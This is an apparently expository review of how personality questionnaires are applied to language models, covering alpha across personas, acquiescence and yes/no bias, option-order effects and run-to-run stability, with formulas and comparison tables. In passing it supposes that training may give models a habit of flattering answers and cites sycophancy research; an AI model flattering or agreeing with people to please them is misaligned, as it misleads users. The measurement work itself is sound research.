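Very consistent answers across personas can be a sign that a model is simulating people poorly. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reports an alpha of 1.00 for extraversion across personas generated by GPT-4, and interprets high alphas as a sign of coherent personalities. But an alpha that high requires the items to be almost perfectly correlated, which leaves hardly any room for people who are talkative but dislike parties, and real populations include many of them. *The Average Patient* (2026) cites earlier findings that simulated survey respondents vary less than real ones and match individuals worse than they match group averages. The way personas are described also matters. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research showing that models answering as personas built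 from real people's demographic details produce data with poor psychometric properties.

A model can have a high alpha even without a persona. Sühr and colleagues also tested the models without personas, fixing the answer to the first question at one of the five options and then asking the other 59 questions in the same conversation. Llama 2's average alpha was 0.96, higher than with personas, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 0.67 and 0.65. The researchers varied only that first answer between Llama 2's questionnaires, so a tendency to follow earlier answers could explain why the rest moved together.

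A defender of the persona method could instead look at the average scores across roles. Given the same biographies, the instruction-trained versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral scored higher on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and lower on neuroticism, than the versions without that training. A shift that persists over 50 characters may well reflect a lasting effect of training, even if it is only a habit of giving flattering answers. But the evidence for that effect comes from the average scores, and alpha doesn't strengthen it.

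The choice of figure therefore depends on the claim. Someone who wants simulated people for a survey needs alpha across personas, a check of the factor structure, and a comparison with real respondents. A claim that GPT-4o itself is extraverted has to be based on its answers without a persona, for which we can calculate the spread across items but not a useful alpha.

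## Separating a trait from a habit of agreeing or disagreeing

A model's item spread without a persona can be large because the model has no clear trait, or because it has one but also tends to agree with whatever statement it receives. Researchers can distinguish these cases from the raw answers, before flipping the reverse-keyed ones. A trait such as extraversion raises the answers to forward-keyed items and lowers the answers to reverse-keyed ones, while a habit of agreeing raises both.

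### Estimating the trait and the bias

Meyer and colleagues express this as a formula. On a scale from 1 to 5, they treat each raw answer as

answer = 3 + k(θ − 3) + b + noise

Here θ is the respondent's level of the trait, b is their response bias, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Only the trait term changes sign with the key. Someone with θ = 4 and b = 0.5 would answer about 4.5 on forward-keyed extraversion items and 2.5 on reverse-keyed ones. An equally extraverted person without the bias would answer 4 and 2.

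Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. If F is the mean raw answer to the forward-keyed items and R is the mean raw answer to the reverse-keyed items, then F = θ + b and R = 6 − θ + b. Subtracting and adding these equations gives

θ = 3 + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − 3

b is positive if the respondent tends to agree and negative if it tends to disagree. If BART answered "very accurate" to everything, as its scores suggest, F and R were both 5. That makes θ 3 and b 2 on every trait, so BART no longer appears extraverted, disagreeable and neurotic.

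That profile came from the mix of forward- and reverse-keyed items. If a share p of the items is forward-keyed, the ordinary trait score is θ + (2p − 1)b, where θ is the trait level and b is the bias toward agreeing. Johnson's inventory has 24 items per trait. For extraversion, 18 are forward-keyed, which adds 0.5b to the score. For agreeableness, only 7 are, which subtracts about 0.42b. On an inventory with equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, the bias cancels out.

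Both formulas require the raw answers and the key for every item. Mistakes with either can change the results. *Probable but Not Valid* rescored an earlier audit of 37 models, flipping the models' answers to reverse-keyed items before comparing them with people's answers, and the ranking of the models changed.

### How bias adds to the item spread

Balancing removes bias from the average but not from the spread. After reverse-scoring, the forward-keyed answers average θ + b and the reverse-keyed ones average 6 − R, which is θ − b. The two sets of answers therefore lie 2b apart. Splitting the variance into a part within the sets and a part between them, as with facets earlier, gives

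σ² = W + 4p(1 − p)b²

where W is the variance within each key, averaged in proportion to the number of items. With constant answering W is 0, which leaves the formula for constant answers given earlier. On a balanced inventory, p is one half and the equation shortens to σ² = W + b².

Three imaginary respondents on a balanced inventory all have an item spread of 1:

| | Raw answers to forward-keyed items | Raw answers to reverse-keyed items | Trait score | Item spread | Estimated trait (θ) | Estimated bias (b) |
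|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | All 4 | All 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Farid | All 5 | All 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Greta | Half 5, half 3 | Half 1, half 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Emma agrees with everything. Farid is extraverted and also inclined to agree, so he strongly accepts the extraverted statements but is reluctant to reject the introverted ones. Greta is not inclined to agree, but she is much more extraverted on some items than on others. Jiang and colleagues' requirement that the score be away from 3 excludes Emma but does not separate Farid from Greta, who have the same trait score and spread. The two estimates separate all three.

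All of Farid's variance is bias, and his answers are perfectly uniform once we remove it, while all of Greta's variance is within the keys. A fair application of the consistency argument therefore uses √W rather than σ, and θ rather than the raw average where the inventory is unbalanced.

The estimates assume that the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items measure the same trait and are equally easy to accept. If the forward-keyed items were mostly about sociability and the reverse-keyed ones mostly about assertiveness, Farid's answers could come from being very sociable and moderately assertive rather than from a habit of agreeing. A reverse-keyed item can also be easy for a particular respondent to accept. A chatbot that truthfully accepts "Know the answers to many questions" raises its R for agreeableness, and therefore its estimated bias. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their model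 leaves out item difficulty and any preference for the extremes or the middle of the scale.

### Agreement in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2

Sühr and colleagues had already measured a habit of agreeing in three models. They gave each model the 50-item IPIP questionnaire without a persona and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. Their measure, agree bias, is the average scored answer to forward-keyed items minus the average scored answer to reverse-keyed items. In raw answers this is F − (6 − R), or F + R − 6, which is twice b. A program that always agreed strongly would score 4.

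People averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6 (b = 0.3), and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 both scored about 1.5 (b = 0.75). Fewer than one person in 200 would be expected to show as much agreement as Llama 2 or GPT-3.5. GPT-4's score was higher than that of 89% of people, which is high but within the human range. Because the measure pools all five traits, a respondent's trait profile could affect it slightly if some traits have mostly forward-keyed items and others mostly reverse-keyed ones.

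We can use this result to check roughly whether a habit of agreeing caused GPT-3.5's large item spreads in Jiang and colleagues' study. On their inventory, a bias of 0.75 would contribute between 0.42 and 0.56 to the variance, depending on the trait's mix of positively and negatively keyed items. That is only 16% to 31% of the variance GPT-3.5 showed. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, and its bias could differ between questionnaires. But on these figures, most of the scatter came from GPT-3.5 giving different answers to items keyed in the same direction, as Greta did.

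### Fifty-six models compared with people

Three models are too few to show whether this is a general problem. Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models, all trained to follow instructions. Forty-six were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary: three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, one Gemini and one Grok. Each model answered the 300-item IPIP-NEO one item at a time in a fresh conversation, at temperature 0. Meyer and colleagues compared the models with 20,993 people.

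Their test uses the correlation between F and R across respondents. The correlation will be negative if respondents differ mainly in extraversion, because those with a higher F will have a lower R. It will be positive if they differ mainly in how readily they agree, because those with a higher F will also have a higher R. The table gives the results.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
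|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models | +0.73 | +0.64 | +0.81 | +0.61 | +0.68 |
| 51 models, without constant answerers | +0.63 | +0.57 | +0.74 | +0.55 | +0.59 |
| 20,993 people | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |

The signs are opposite on every trait. Five models gave the same number for all 300 items. Most were small, but one had 30 billion parameters. Leaving out these five models lowers the correlations a little and changes none of the signs.

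The correlation also shows how much of the difference between respondents is bias. Assume that trait and bias are independent of each other. The covariance of F and R is then the variance of b minus the variance of θ, while F and R each have a variance equal to the sum of the two. Dividing gives the correlation, r, and rearranging gives

share of bias = Var(b) / (Var(θ) + Var(b)) = (1 + r)/2

For neuroticism, bias accounted for (1 − 0.82)/2, or 9%, of the variation between people and (1 + 0.68)/2, or 84%, of the variation between models. Across the five traits, it accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation between people and 81% to 90% of the variation between models.

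### What the bias share leaves open

These percentages describe differences between models, not the answers of any one model. A high percentage for bias means only that the models differ less in the trait than in bias. For example, three models could all have θ = 4.5 for agreeableness, with biases of −0.3, 0 and 0.3. Their values of F would be 4.2, 4.5 and 4.8, and their values of R would be 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8. F and R would have a correlation of exactly +1, so bias would account for 100% of the variation between the models. Yet each model would firmly accept agreeable statements and firmly reject disagreeable ones.

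This case is plausible, because models may well resemble one another in their traits. Zierahn and colleagues found that alignment training moves scores towards socially desirable traits, and a shift shared across models would leave little trait variation for Meyer and colleagues' correlation to detect. To judge a single model, we need its own trait θ and bias b. Meyer and colleagues calculated these and report that the models cluster near the midpoint on the trait but spread widely on the bias. This result is stronger evidence against models having pronounced personalities than the 81% to 90% figure is.

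Even a θ well away from 3 would not prove a trait. A respondent trying to look good agrees with flattering statements and disagrees with unflattering ones, and the formulas count this pattern as a trait rather than a bias.

Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased. The size of the bias, regardless of direction, had correlations of −0.14 to −0.25 with the logarithm of the parameter count, and none of the five correlations was statistically significant. The strongest explains only about 6% of the variation in bias.

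The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones, significantly so for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about double the median on openness and extraversion, and was between one and two times the median on neuroticism.

Meyer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even the most capable models remain outside the human range, partly because they compare the models with the average human, whose bias is very small. They reason that averaging removes the noise in people's answers, which is fair, since a model at temperature 0 has no comparable noise. But averaging 20,993 people also cancels real biases, because some people lean towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing. Most individuals would look biased next to that average too. Comparing the models with individual people is more informative,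 and the proprietary models passed that comparison on two of the five traits.

The same caution applies to their demonstration that researchers can manufacture a profile by choosing items. The forward-keyed items alone give a trait score of θ + b, and the reverse-keyed items alone give θ − b. A model with θ = 3 and b = 0.5 would score 3.5 for extraversion on the first set and 2.5 on the second, in the same sitting. Across a set of personality and risk measures, the average size of the bias ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 among the models, with a mean of 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.48 for the open-weight ones. The figure for the average human was 0.09. Even with that caution, the differences between models are substantial, so a published profile from an unbalanced questionnaire may reflect the questionnaire more than the model. The gap between models and people is harder to estimate, because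 the human figure again comes from averaging.

### Why alpha falls when half the items are reverse-keyed

Suppose again that ten forward-keyed items have an average correlation of 0.61, and so an alpha of about 0.94. Suppose also that those correlations come entirely from differences in how readily respondents agree, and that we then rewrite five of the items to be reverse-keyed.

Ten items make 45 pairs. In 20 of them, both items have the same key, and their scored answers still correlate at +0.61. In the other 25, the items have opposite keys, so reverse-scoring one of them changes the correlation to −0.61. The average correlation is (20 × 0.61 − 25 × 0.61)/45, or about −0.07, and alpha becomes −1.74, even though the respondents have not changed. When respondents differ in a real trait such as extraversion, however, their scored answers rise and fall together whatever the key.

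Meyer and colleagues looked for this pattern across 29 instruments, their word for a scale or task that measures one trait or facet. Five were the Big Five scales, and the other 24, which included behavioural tasks as well as questionnaires, came from a set of risk-taking measures that 1,507 people had completed. Tasks can have keys too. For example, the riskier of two lotteries can be option A in some problems and option B in others, which distinguishes a respondent who likes risk from one who always picks B.

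The more reverse-keyed items a scale had, as a share of the total, the less the models' answers to its items correlated with each other on average (r = −0.95). On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, alpha ran from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced scales, the average correlation between items fell to about 0 and alpha was sometimes negative, as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task. The relation was much weaker in people (r = −0.41). Their answers were less consistent than the models' on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items and more consistent on balanced ones, as we would expect if the models' consistency came from a bias toward agreeing or disagreeing and people's came from traits.

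Bias seems to explain the result better than trouble with negations does. Reverse-keyed items often contain a negation, which language models sometimes mishandle. But one of the risk questionnaires has an explicit negation in only 1 of its 30 items, and leaving out the negated reverse-keyed items of the IPIP-NEO changed the correlations between F and R by no more than 0.08. The relation also held when the researchers showed the models their earlier answers, reversed the order of the options, or read the models' probabilities instead of their text. It was about as strong among models above the median size as among those below it.

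The evidence is less clear for one behavioural task, the choices between described gambles, because the position of the risky option coincided with whether the gamble was about gains or losses. A respondent that gambles to avoid a loss but not to make a gain would therefore appear to prefer one position. This problem affects only one of the 29 instruments, so it hardly changes the overall correlation, but it shows that two sets of items can differ in more than their key.

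Agreement alone could not have produced the high alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues obtained with personas, because the IPIP-NEO they used has nearly equal numbers of items keyed in each direction. Personas that differ in extraversion create the trait variation that models seem to lack by default. Meyer and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about reliability figures from one-directional scales and about comparisons of models without personas, but it does not show that a model fails to understand the items.

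### Which way the bias runs

Sühr and colleagues suggest that training could explain their results, because developers train chatbots on people's ratings of answers, and the raters may prefer answers that agree with them. If that were the whole explanation, nearly all models should lean towards agreeing. Meyer and colleagues found that some models lean towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, and they doubt that a habit of pleasing the user can account for this. They also found that each model's bias was fairly stable within a questionnaire, though less so between questionnaires and tasks, so it isn't just noise. They do not claim to know its cause.

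Psychologists estimate that people's tendency to agree, called acquiescence, shifts answers by about 10%. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models for this tendency, using thousands of questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. In the neutral version, the model chose between two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions stated the first option as a claim and asked whether it was true, whether the model agreed with it, or whether the model disagreed with it.

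In English, all five models rejected the first option more often when it was posed as a yes/no question. GPT-4o did so for 2,145 of 3,394 questions, up from 1,265 in the neutral version. Braun also reports that four of the five models said "no" more often to the "disagree" wording, and concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it means agreeing or disagreeing.

The published counts do not support that conclusion. Saying "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" amounts to choosing "valid", the first option. Braun compares the number of "no" answers with how often the model had chosen the second option in the neutral version. But all five models said "no" less often than they had chosen the first option in that version. GPT-4o, for instance, chose the first option 2,129 times but said "no" to the "disagree" wording 1,476 times.

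A better test is to add up the "yes" answers to both opposite wordings, for the same reason that a questionnaire needs both positively and negatively keyed items. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, so its total should equal the number of pairs, 3,394.

| | "Yes" to "Do you agree …?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree …?" | Excess of "yes" over 3,394 | Excess as a share of questions |
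|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | +889 | +26% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | +682 | +20% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | +952 | +28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | +1,020 | +30% |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | −59 | −2% |

By this test, four of the models lean towards "yes" in English and GPT-4o is almost neutral. All five lean towards "yes" in Polish, but only two do in German. These figures remove the main evidence for a general habit of saying "no", but they don't establish a general habit of agreeing, because Braun tried only one wording of each kind and used only legal texts.

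Later work also suggests that models don't all lean the same way. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong leanings towards "yes" in some models and towards "no" in others. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that the leaning can also be small. It asked models both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, and the excess of "yes" answers on moral questions never exceeded 6.6 percentage points, though it was distinguishable from zero in five models.

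Some apparent agreement may be a bias toward a particular word or toward an option's position. Huang (2026) separated these effects in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The models judged moral dilemmas, and the questions asked either whether they approved or whether they opposed. Huang also varied which option came first and, in some trials, replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The resulting measures run from −1 to +1.

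Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest overall bias, at −0.91. Of this, −0.70 was a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 a bias towards the option printed last. With neutral labels, it had no clear bias towards affirming or denying. GPT-5.6 Luna's overall bias on the yes/no questions was only −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, the largest such bias in the study. A researcher who asked only the paired yes/no questions would have judged Luna nearly free of bias.

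Huang found no general improvement in newer models, although some of the largest biases shrank when the models reasoned at length before answering. These results come from yes/no judgements about moral dilemmas, and the same models might behave differently on a five-point personality scale. But they show that b should not automatically be interpreted as a tendency to agree with the questioner. A model could have a positive b because it tends to choose high numbers, or the option at one end of a list, without tending to agree with what it reads.

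### Looking for traits after removing the bias

None of this shows that models have no lasting tendencies, as Meyer and colleagues themselves warn. The questionnaires may be unsuited to models, and questions designed for models might reveal stable differences. The group studied only personality and risk-taking, and only in instruction-trained models. They tested the proprietary models in April and May 2026, and companies have since released newer ones. They think using temperature 0 made little difference to the result, but they did not test this.

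A companion study gives a reason to take their warning seriously. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) asked ten open-weight models to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how pleasant, exciting or moral they were. Each model rated each word five times at temperature 1. They then divided the variation in the ratings into four parts: differences between words that the models agreed on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's distinctive ratings of particular words, and chance.

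The particular views accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for whether a word seemed masculine or feminine. A model's departures from the consensus on one quality were also easier to predict from its own departures on the other 13 than from those of other models. Kriegmair and Wulff's method could have found only a general response bias, but it found differences between models that such a bias cannot explain. Still, rating words is very different from describing oneself, and an unusual view of a word's gender is not a personality trait in the sense of the Big Five.

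Results from questionnaires written for models are less clear. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote items about chatbot behaviors, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and reverse-keyed about half of them. The answers of 25 models formed five groups, with alphas of 0.93 or higher. This seems at first to contradict Meyer and colleagues, who found that the models' consistency vanished on balanced scales.

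The scoring may explain the difference. Contreras decided which items to flip by looking at how they varied together in the models' answers. If the models differed mainly in how readily they agreed, their ratings of a statement and its opposite would rise and fall together. Neither item would then be flipped, and a habit of agreeing would again produce a high alpha. Contreras has published the models' answers, so other researchers can check whether the flipped items are the ones originally written as reverse-keyed, and can calculate b for each of the 25 models.

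## Repeating the test with different order, wording and context

A model that answers every extraversion item alike today may answer them all at a different level tomorrow. Researchers therefore repeat the test and calculate the run-to-run spread, the standard deviation of the answers to the same item across repetitions. Three invented models, each answering four extraversion items three times, show how far this can differ from the item spread:

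| | Scored answers in run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Item spread in each run | Run-to-run spread of each item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5, 1, 5, 1 | 5, 1, 5, 1 | 5, 1, 5, 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Model B | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1.63 |
| Model C | 4, 5, 4, 4 | 4, 5, 4, 4 | 4, 5, 4, 4 | 0.43 | 0 |

Model A is perfectly steady across runs, but its answers describe someone very extraverted on half the items and very introverted on the rest. Model B has the smallest possible item spread in every run, but a researcher who tested it once could report an extreme extravert or an extreme introvert, depending on the run. Only Model C gives the answers we would expect from a stable trait.

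We learn little from sending the same prompt again at temperature 0, because a model that gives a 51% probability to answering 4 and 49% to answering 2 will answer 4 every time and look certain. A useful repetition either samples at a higher temperature or changes something that shouldn't matter to a respondent with a trait, such as the order of the questions. Changing the prompt also tests consistency across situations, but only slightly, since the model is still answering a questionnaire.

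### Reversed options and reworded instructions

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, asked the same questions using three prompts with the same meaning, and the same model got significantly different personality scores. They also reversed the order of the answer options, which doesn't affect people's results. Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, had proposed as a minimum requirement that this order shouldn't affect a model's answers either, which they called option-order symmetry. None of their five models, with 1.5 billion to 30 billion parameters, met this requirement. Either the answers changed with the order, or the model ignored the situation in the question.

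Small models were still failing two years later. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) used tests of sexism, racism and morality, and confirmed an earlier finding by Shu and colleagues that models have trouble staying consistent when the options are reversed. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on one racism scale, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on a sexism scale. Changing the punctuation at the end of the question had much less effect, and most models kept at least 75% of their answers. In *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes, models' scores with the two option orders correlated at 0.93, and the average shift of 0.03 was indistinguishable from zero. But the average shift can be near zero even if some models' scores rise and others' fall.

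Reversing the order of the answer options exposes a model that always picks the first one, because its answer changes from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". It does not expose a model that always picks "agree", wherever that option appears. Rewording an item doesn't either, as long as agreeing with the new version still counts toward the same end of the trait. The response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured persisted when the options were reversed, so a model can pass these tests because it has a stable response habit, even if it has no trait.

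### Huang and colleagues' 2,500 settings

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, tested whether such changes matter in combination. They gave the 44-item BFI to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B in 2,500 settings, using every combination of five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five styles of option label (such as "a, b" or "1, 2") and two option orders. They presented the items in random order, 17 to 27 at a time, and set the temperature to 0.

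The paper gives detailed results for GPT-3.5. Across all settings, its trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and 0.4 for extraversion and neuroticism. The researchers also compared the average score under each option, such as Roman numerals or French, with the average under all others. Only 7 of the 135 differences exceeded 0.15. They concluded that GPT-3.5 has stable personality traits.

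Those comparisons can detect a factor that matters by itself but can miss a harmful combination. About 3% of the settings gave scores far from the rest, and nearly all of those settings combined numbered options, a descending scale (where 1 means strong agreement) and Arabic or Chinese. Huang and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 mixed up what the numbers meant, in which case the unusual scores came from misreading the scale rather than from a change of personality.

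Huang and colleagues' result also conflicts with that of Gupta and colleagues, whose three prompts were all among the five instructions. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because they averaged the answers, while the earlier study used the most frequent one. That may partly explain the conflict, but a statistically significant difference can also be small.

### PERSIST and its 250 question orders

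Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. Their test, PERSIST, combines the BFI with the 27-item Short Dark Triad. In the main experiment, each model answered the 71 questions one at a time in a continuing conversation, and repeated this for 250 different orders. The temperature was 0, so changes in a model's answers came from what preceded each question. Another experiment used 100 rewordings of each item. In total, the researchers collected more than 2 million answers.

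The abstract gives the number of models as 25, but the methods section lists 29. The group used four of these, two GPT-OSS models and two Claude models, only to study reasoning, and the abstract's count probably dates from before they were added. The statistical tests of rewording and conversation history cover 23 models, only four of which have 50 billion parameters or more.

Larger models gave steadier answers, but the spread of answers to a typical question across runs stayed above 0.3 even in models with over 400 billion parameters. Tosato and colleagues, who presented the work at the AAAI conference in 2026, describe this as substantial instability. The result for models of that size comes from at most two models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. According to the methods section, the DeepSeek models took part only in the reasoning experiments, but the figures show DeepSeek-V3 in the other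 experiments too.

Tosato and colleagues note that larger models give more extreme answers, which leaves less room for variation. This may explain part of the larger models' greater consistency. An average near the end of the scale limits how much repeated answers can vary, just as it limits the spread across items.

The group replaced items about human life, rewriting "Is depressed, blue" as "Focuses on negative aspects", for example, but the spread stayed about the same. This counts against the idea that models' answers vary only because the statements don't apply to them.

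### Reasoning and conversation history

Letting a model reason before answering usually made its answers less consistent. This happened when the researchers raised GPT-OSS's reasoning effort and when they switched reasoning on in Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models generally became more certain of each answer, even though their answers varied more from run to run. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification each time, which then determines its answer.

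Chance could explain much of this difference. Reasoning models work badly at temperature 0, so the group ran this comparison at 0.6. A model that replies with one digit makes a single random choice, while a model that first writes a paragraph makes hundreds, any of which may change its argument. The result is still relevant to how people use these models, but it doesn't show that their tendencies are less settled when they reason.

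The researchers asked reworded questions both within a continuing conversation and separately. Keeping the conversation history greatly increased the spread in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters but reduced it in the four larger ones. A small model may be copying its own recent answers, as Llama 2 may have done when Sühr and colleagues fixed its first answer. Such a model would resemble Model B, giving similar answers within each run but different ones between runs, so a low item spread from one long conversation needs to be checked in separate conversations. In the larger models, the earlier questions seem to have made the task clearer, though four models are a small sample.

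### Why the two verdicts differ

| | Huang and colleagues | Tosato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Instructions, wording, language, labels, option order and item order | Mainly question order, with separate tests of wording, history, reasoning and personas |
| Models | Four, with details mostly for GPT-3.5 | 29, mostly open models of many sizes |
| Spread measured | Trait scores | Answers to single questions |
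| Compared with | Differences between people | No human retest figure |
| Verdict | Stable | Unstable |

PERSIST and the study by Huang and colleagues differ much less in their numbers than in their conclusions. A trait score is an average of answers to single questions, and the spread of an average can never exceed the average spread of the answers in it. GPT-3.5's trait scores had spreads of 0.3 to 0.4, so its answers must have varied by at least that much on average. That makes GPT-3.5 unstable by PERSIST's standard, although Huang and colleagues call it stable. PERSIST's large models would easily pass as stable by Huang and colleagues' standard if their spread is not far above 0.3.

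Averaging answers into a trait score can hide how much they vary. If the answers to nine items each have a run-to-run spread of 0.3 and vary independently, the trait score has a spread of only 0.1. More extremely, if a model always picks the first option on a balanced inventory, reversing the options leaves its trait score at 3, although every answer switches between 5 and 1. Trait scores are the right measure of whether a published profile would come out the same next time, but single questions better show whether the model is answering the questions.

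Huang and colleagues also make the wrong human comparison. They report that GPT-3.5's scores varied less than those of a human sample, whose standard deviations were 0.7 to 0.9, but those figures measure how much people differ from one another. If one person's extraversion score varied from week to week as much as scores vary across a population, we would not call that person's extraversion stable. Varying less than the human sample is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3.5's scores are stable.

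### Whether 0.3 is a large spread

If a model answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth, its answers to that question have a standard deviation of 0.3. An average of 0.3 over 71 questions could also come from a few questions whose answers vary widely and many whose answers never change. Tosato and colleagues warn that answers two or three standard deviations from the average could amount to sudden shifts in behaviour. With a standard deviation of 0.3, an answer three standard deviations away differs from the average by less than one point on the scale.

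To judge whether that is a lot, we need to know how much one person's answers change. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, gave the Chinese BFI-2 to 60 people twice, two weeks apart. The two sets of trait scores correlated at between 0.76 for agreeableness and 0.90 for neuroticism. A retest correlation r implies that a share 1 − r of the variance comes from changes within people, so

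spread within one person = spread between people × √(1 − r)

We can take the spread between people from the human figures in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, which range from 0.66 to 0.90. For extraversion, the correlation is 0.889 and the spread is 0.90, which gives 0.90 × √(1 − 0.889), or 0.30.

Wang and colleagues also gave the questionnaire to four models 100 times each, with a fixed prompt. They report variances of the total over 12 items, so taking the square root and dividing by 12 puts their results on the same scale:

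| Run-to-run spread of trait scores | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, estimated | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 over 2,500 settings | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o, same prompt | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek, same prompt | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| ChatGLM3-6B, same prompt | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
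| Llama 3.1 8B, same prompt | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models are much less stable than people because they take a person's own variance to be close to zero. Their correlations do not support this. On the common scale, the four models vary no more than the human estimate in 19 of 20 cases, and GPT-4o varies at most about half as much as a person on three of the five traits. The human estimate is rough because the spread between people comes from a different sample and a different version of the BFI. Events during the two weeks between tests could also have changed people's answers, whereas the models' answers varied only by chance.

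GPT-3.5's scores varied about as much across ten languages and five instructions as a person's do when the questionnaire stays the same. This is a respectable result, but it doesn't show that GPT-3.5 varies less than people.

The table has no human figure for single questions, and neither study gives one. By the rule about averages, that figure must be at least as large as the trait figure, which is roughly 0.24 to 0.35. If people's changes on different questions were independent, it would be about 0.8 to 1.2. PERSIST's 0.3 is therefore unlikely to be large by human standards, and may be small. Tosato and colleagues still show that order alone changes the answers, but this isn't evidence that the largest models are less steady than people.

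Steady answers are weak evidence of personality if a model is just choosing options near the midpoint. ChatGLM3-6B may be doing this, as ChatGPT did on the BFI. It scored between 2.82 and 3.29 on all five traits, and its answers clustered on one or two neighbouring options.

Newer models are not always more consistent. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave three OpenAI models the BFI 20 times. GPT-3.5's trait scores had spreads of 0.11 to 0.20, while GPT-5's had spreads of 0.16 to 0.37.

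### Retesting after days or months

Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, tested seven models twice, five days apart, and found that stability varied widely. They measured agreement between the two tests with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the BFI-2, GPT-4o's kappas ranged from 0.74 to 0.94, but GPT-4's were below zero on four of the five traits.

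Kappa can be low even when the answers hardly change. Suppose a model answers 4 to all twelve items of a scale, and five days later answers 4 to eleven of them and 5 to the last. Kappa is exactly 0, because two respondents who nearly always choose 4 would be expected to agree on eleven of the twelve items by chance. Model A, with its erratic answers, would get 1 if it repeated them exactly. Kappa therefore tends to be low for the uniform answers that Jiang and colleagues treat as a sign of personality. Bodroža and colleagues found the poorest agreement on scales such as public self-consciousness, where GPT-3 and Mixtral gave the same answer to every item on both occasions, so no coefficient could be calculated.

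Correlations between sessions have the same weakness. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), openness scores from separate sessions correlated at 0.61 when models had personas, roughly ten times the figure without them. Personas may make the answers more consistent, but they also create differences in openness, which can raise the correlation even if consistency doesn't improve.

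The five-day interval also added nothing to running the test twice in a row. A person may have had a bad week, but the models in this study received no updates between the two dates. Huang and colleagues chose a more informative period, testing GPT-3.5 every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, during which OpenAI replaced one version with another. Average scores for each trait stayed within a range of 0.3, so the profile stayed similar after the update, although the highest agreeableness score, 4.37, differed significantly from the overall average of 4.20.

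### Rewording and translation as larger changes

Repeating the same prompt understates how much a score depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues rewrote the BFI-2 in three ways. One version, for example, asked how similar the respondent was to a talkative person, and another had them complete a sentence with a word from "never" to "always". GPT-4o's conscientiousness score was 4.59 on the original questionnaire, 4.79 on one rewrite and 4.06 on another. The 0.73 gap between those two rewrites is about seven times the spread across repeated runs of the original.

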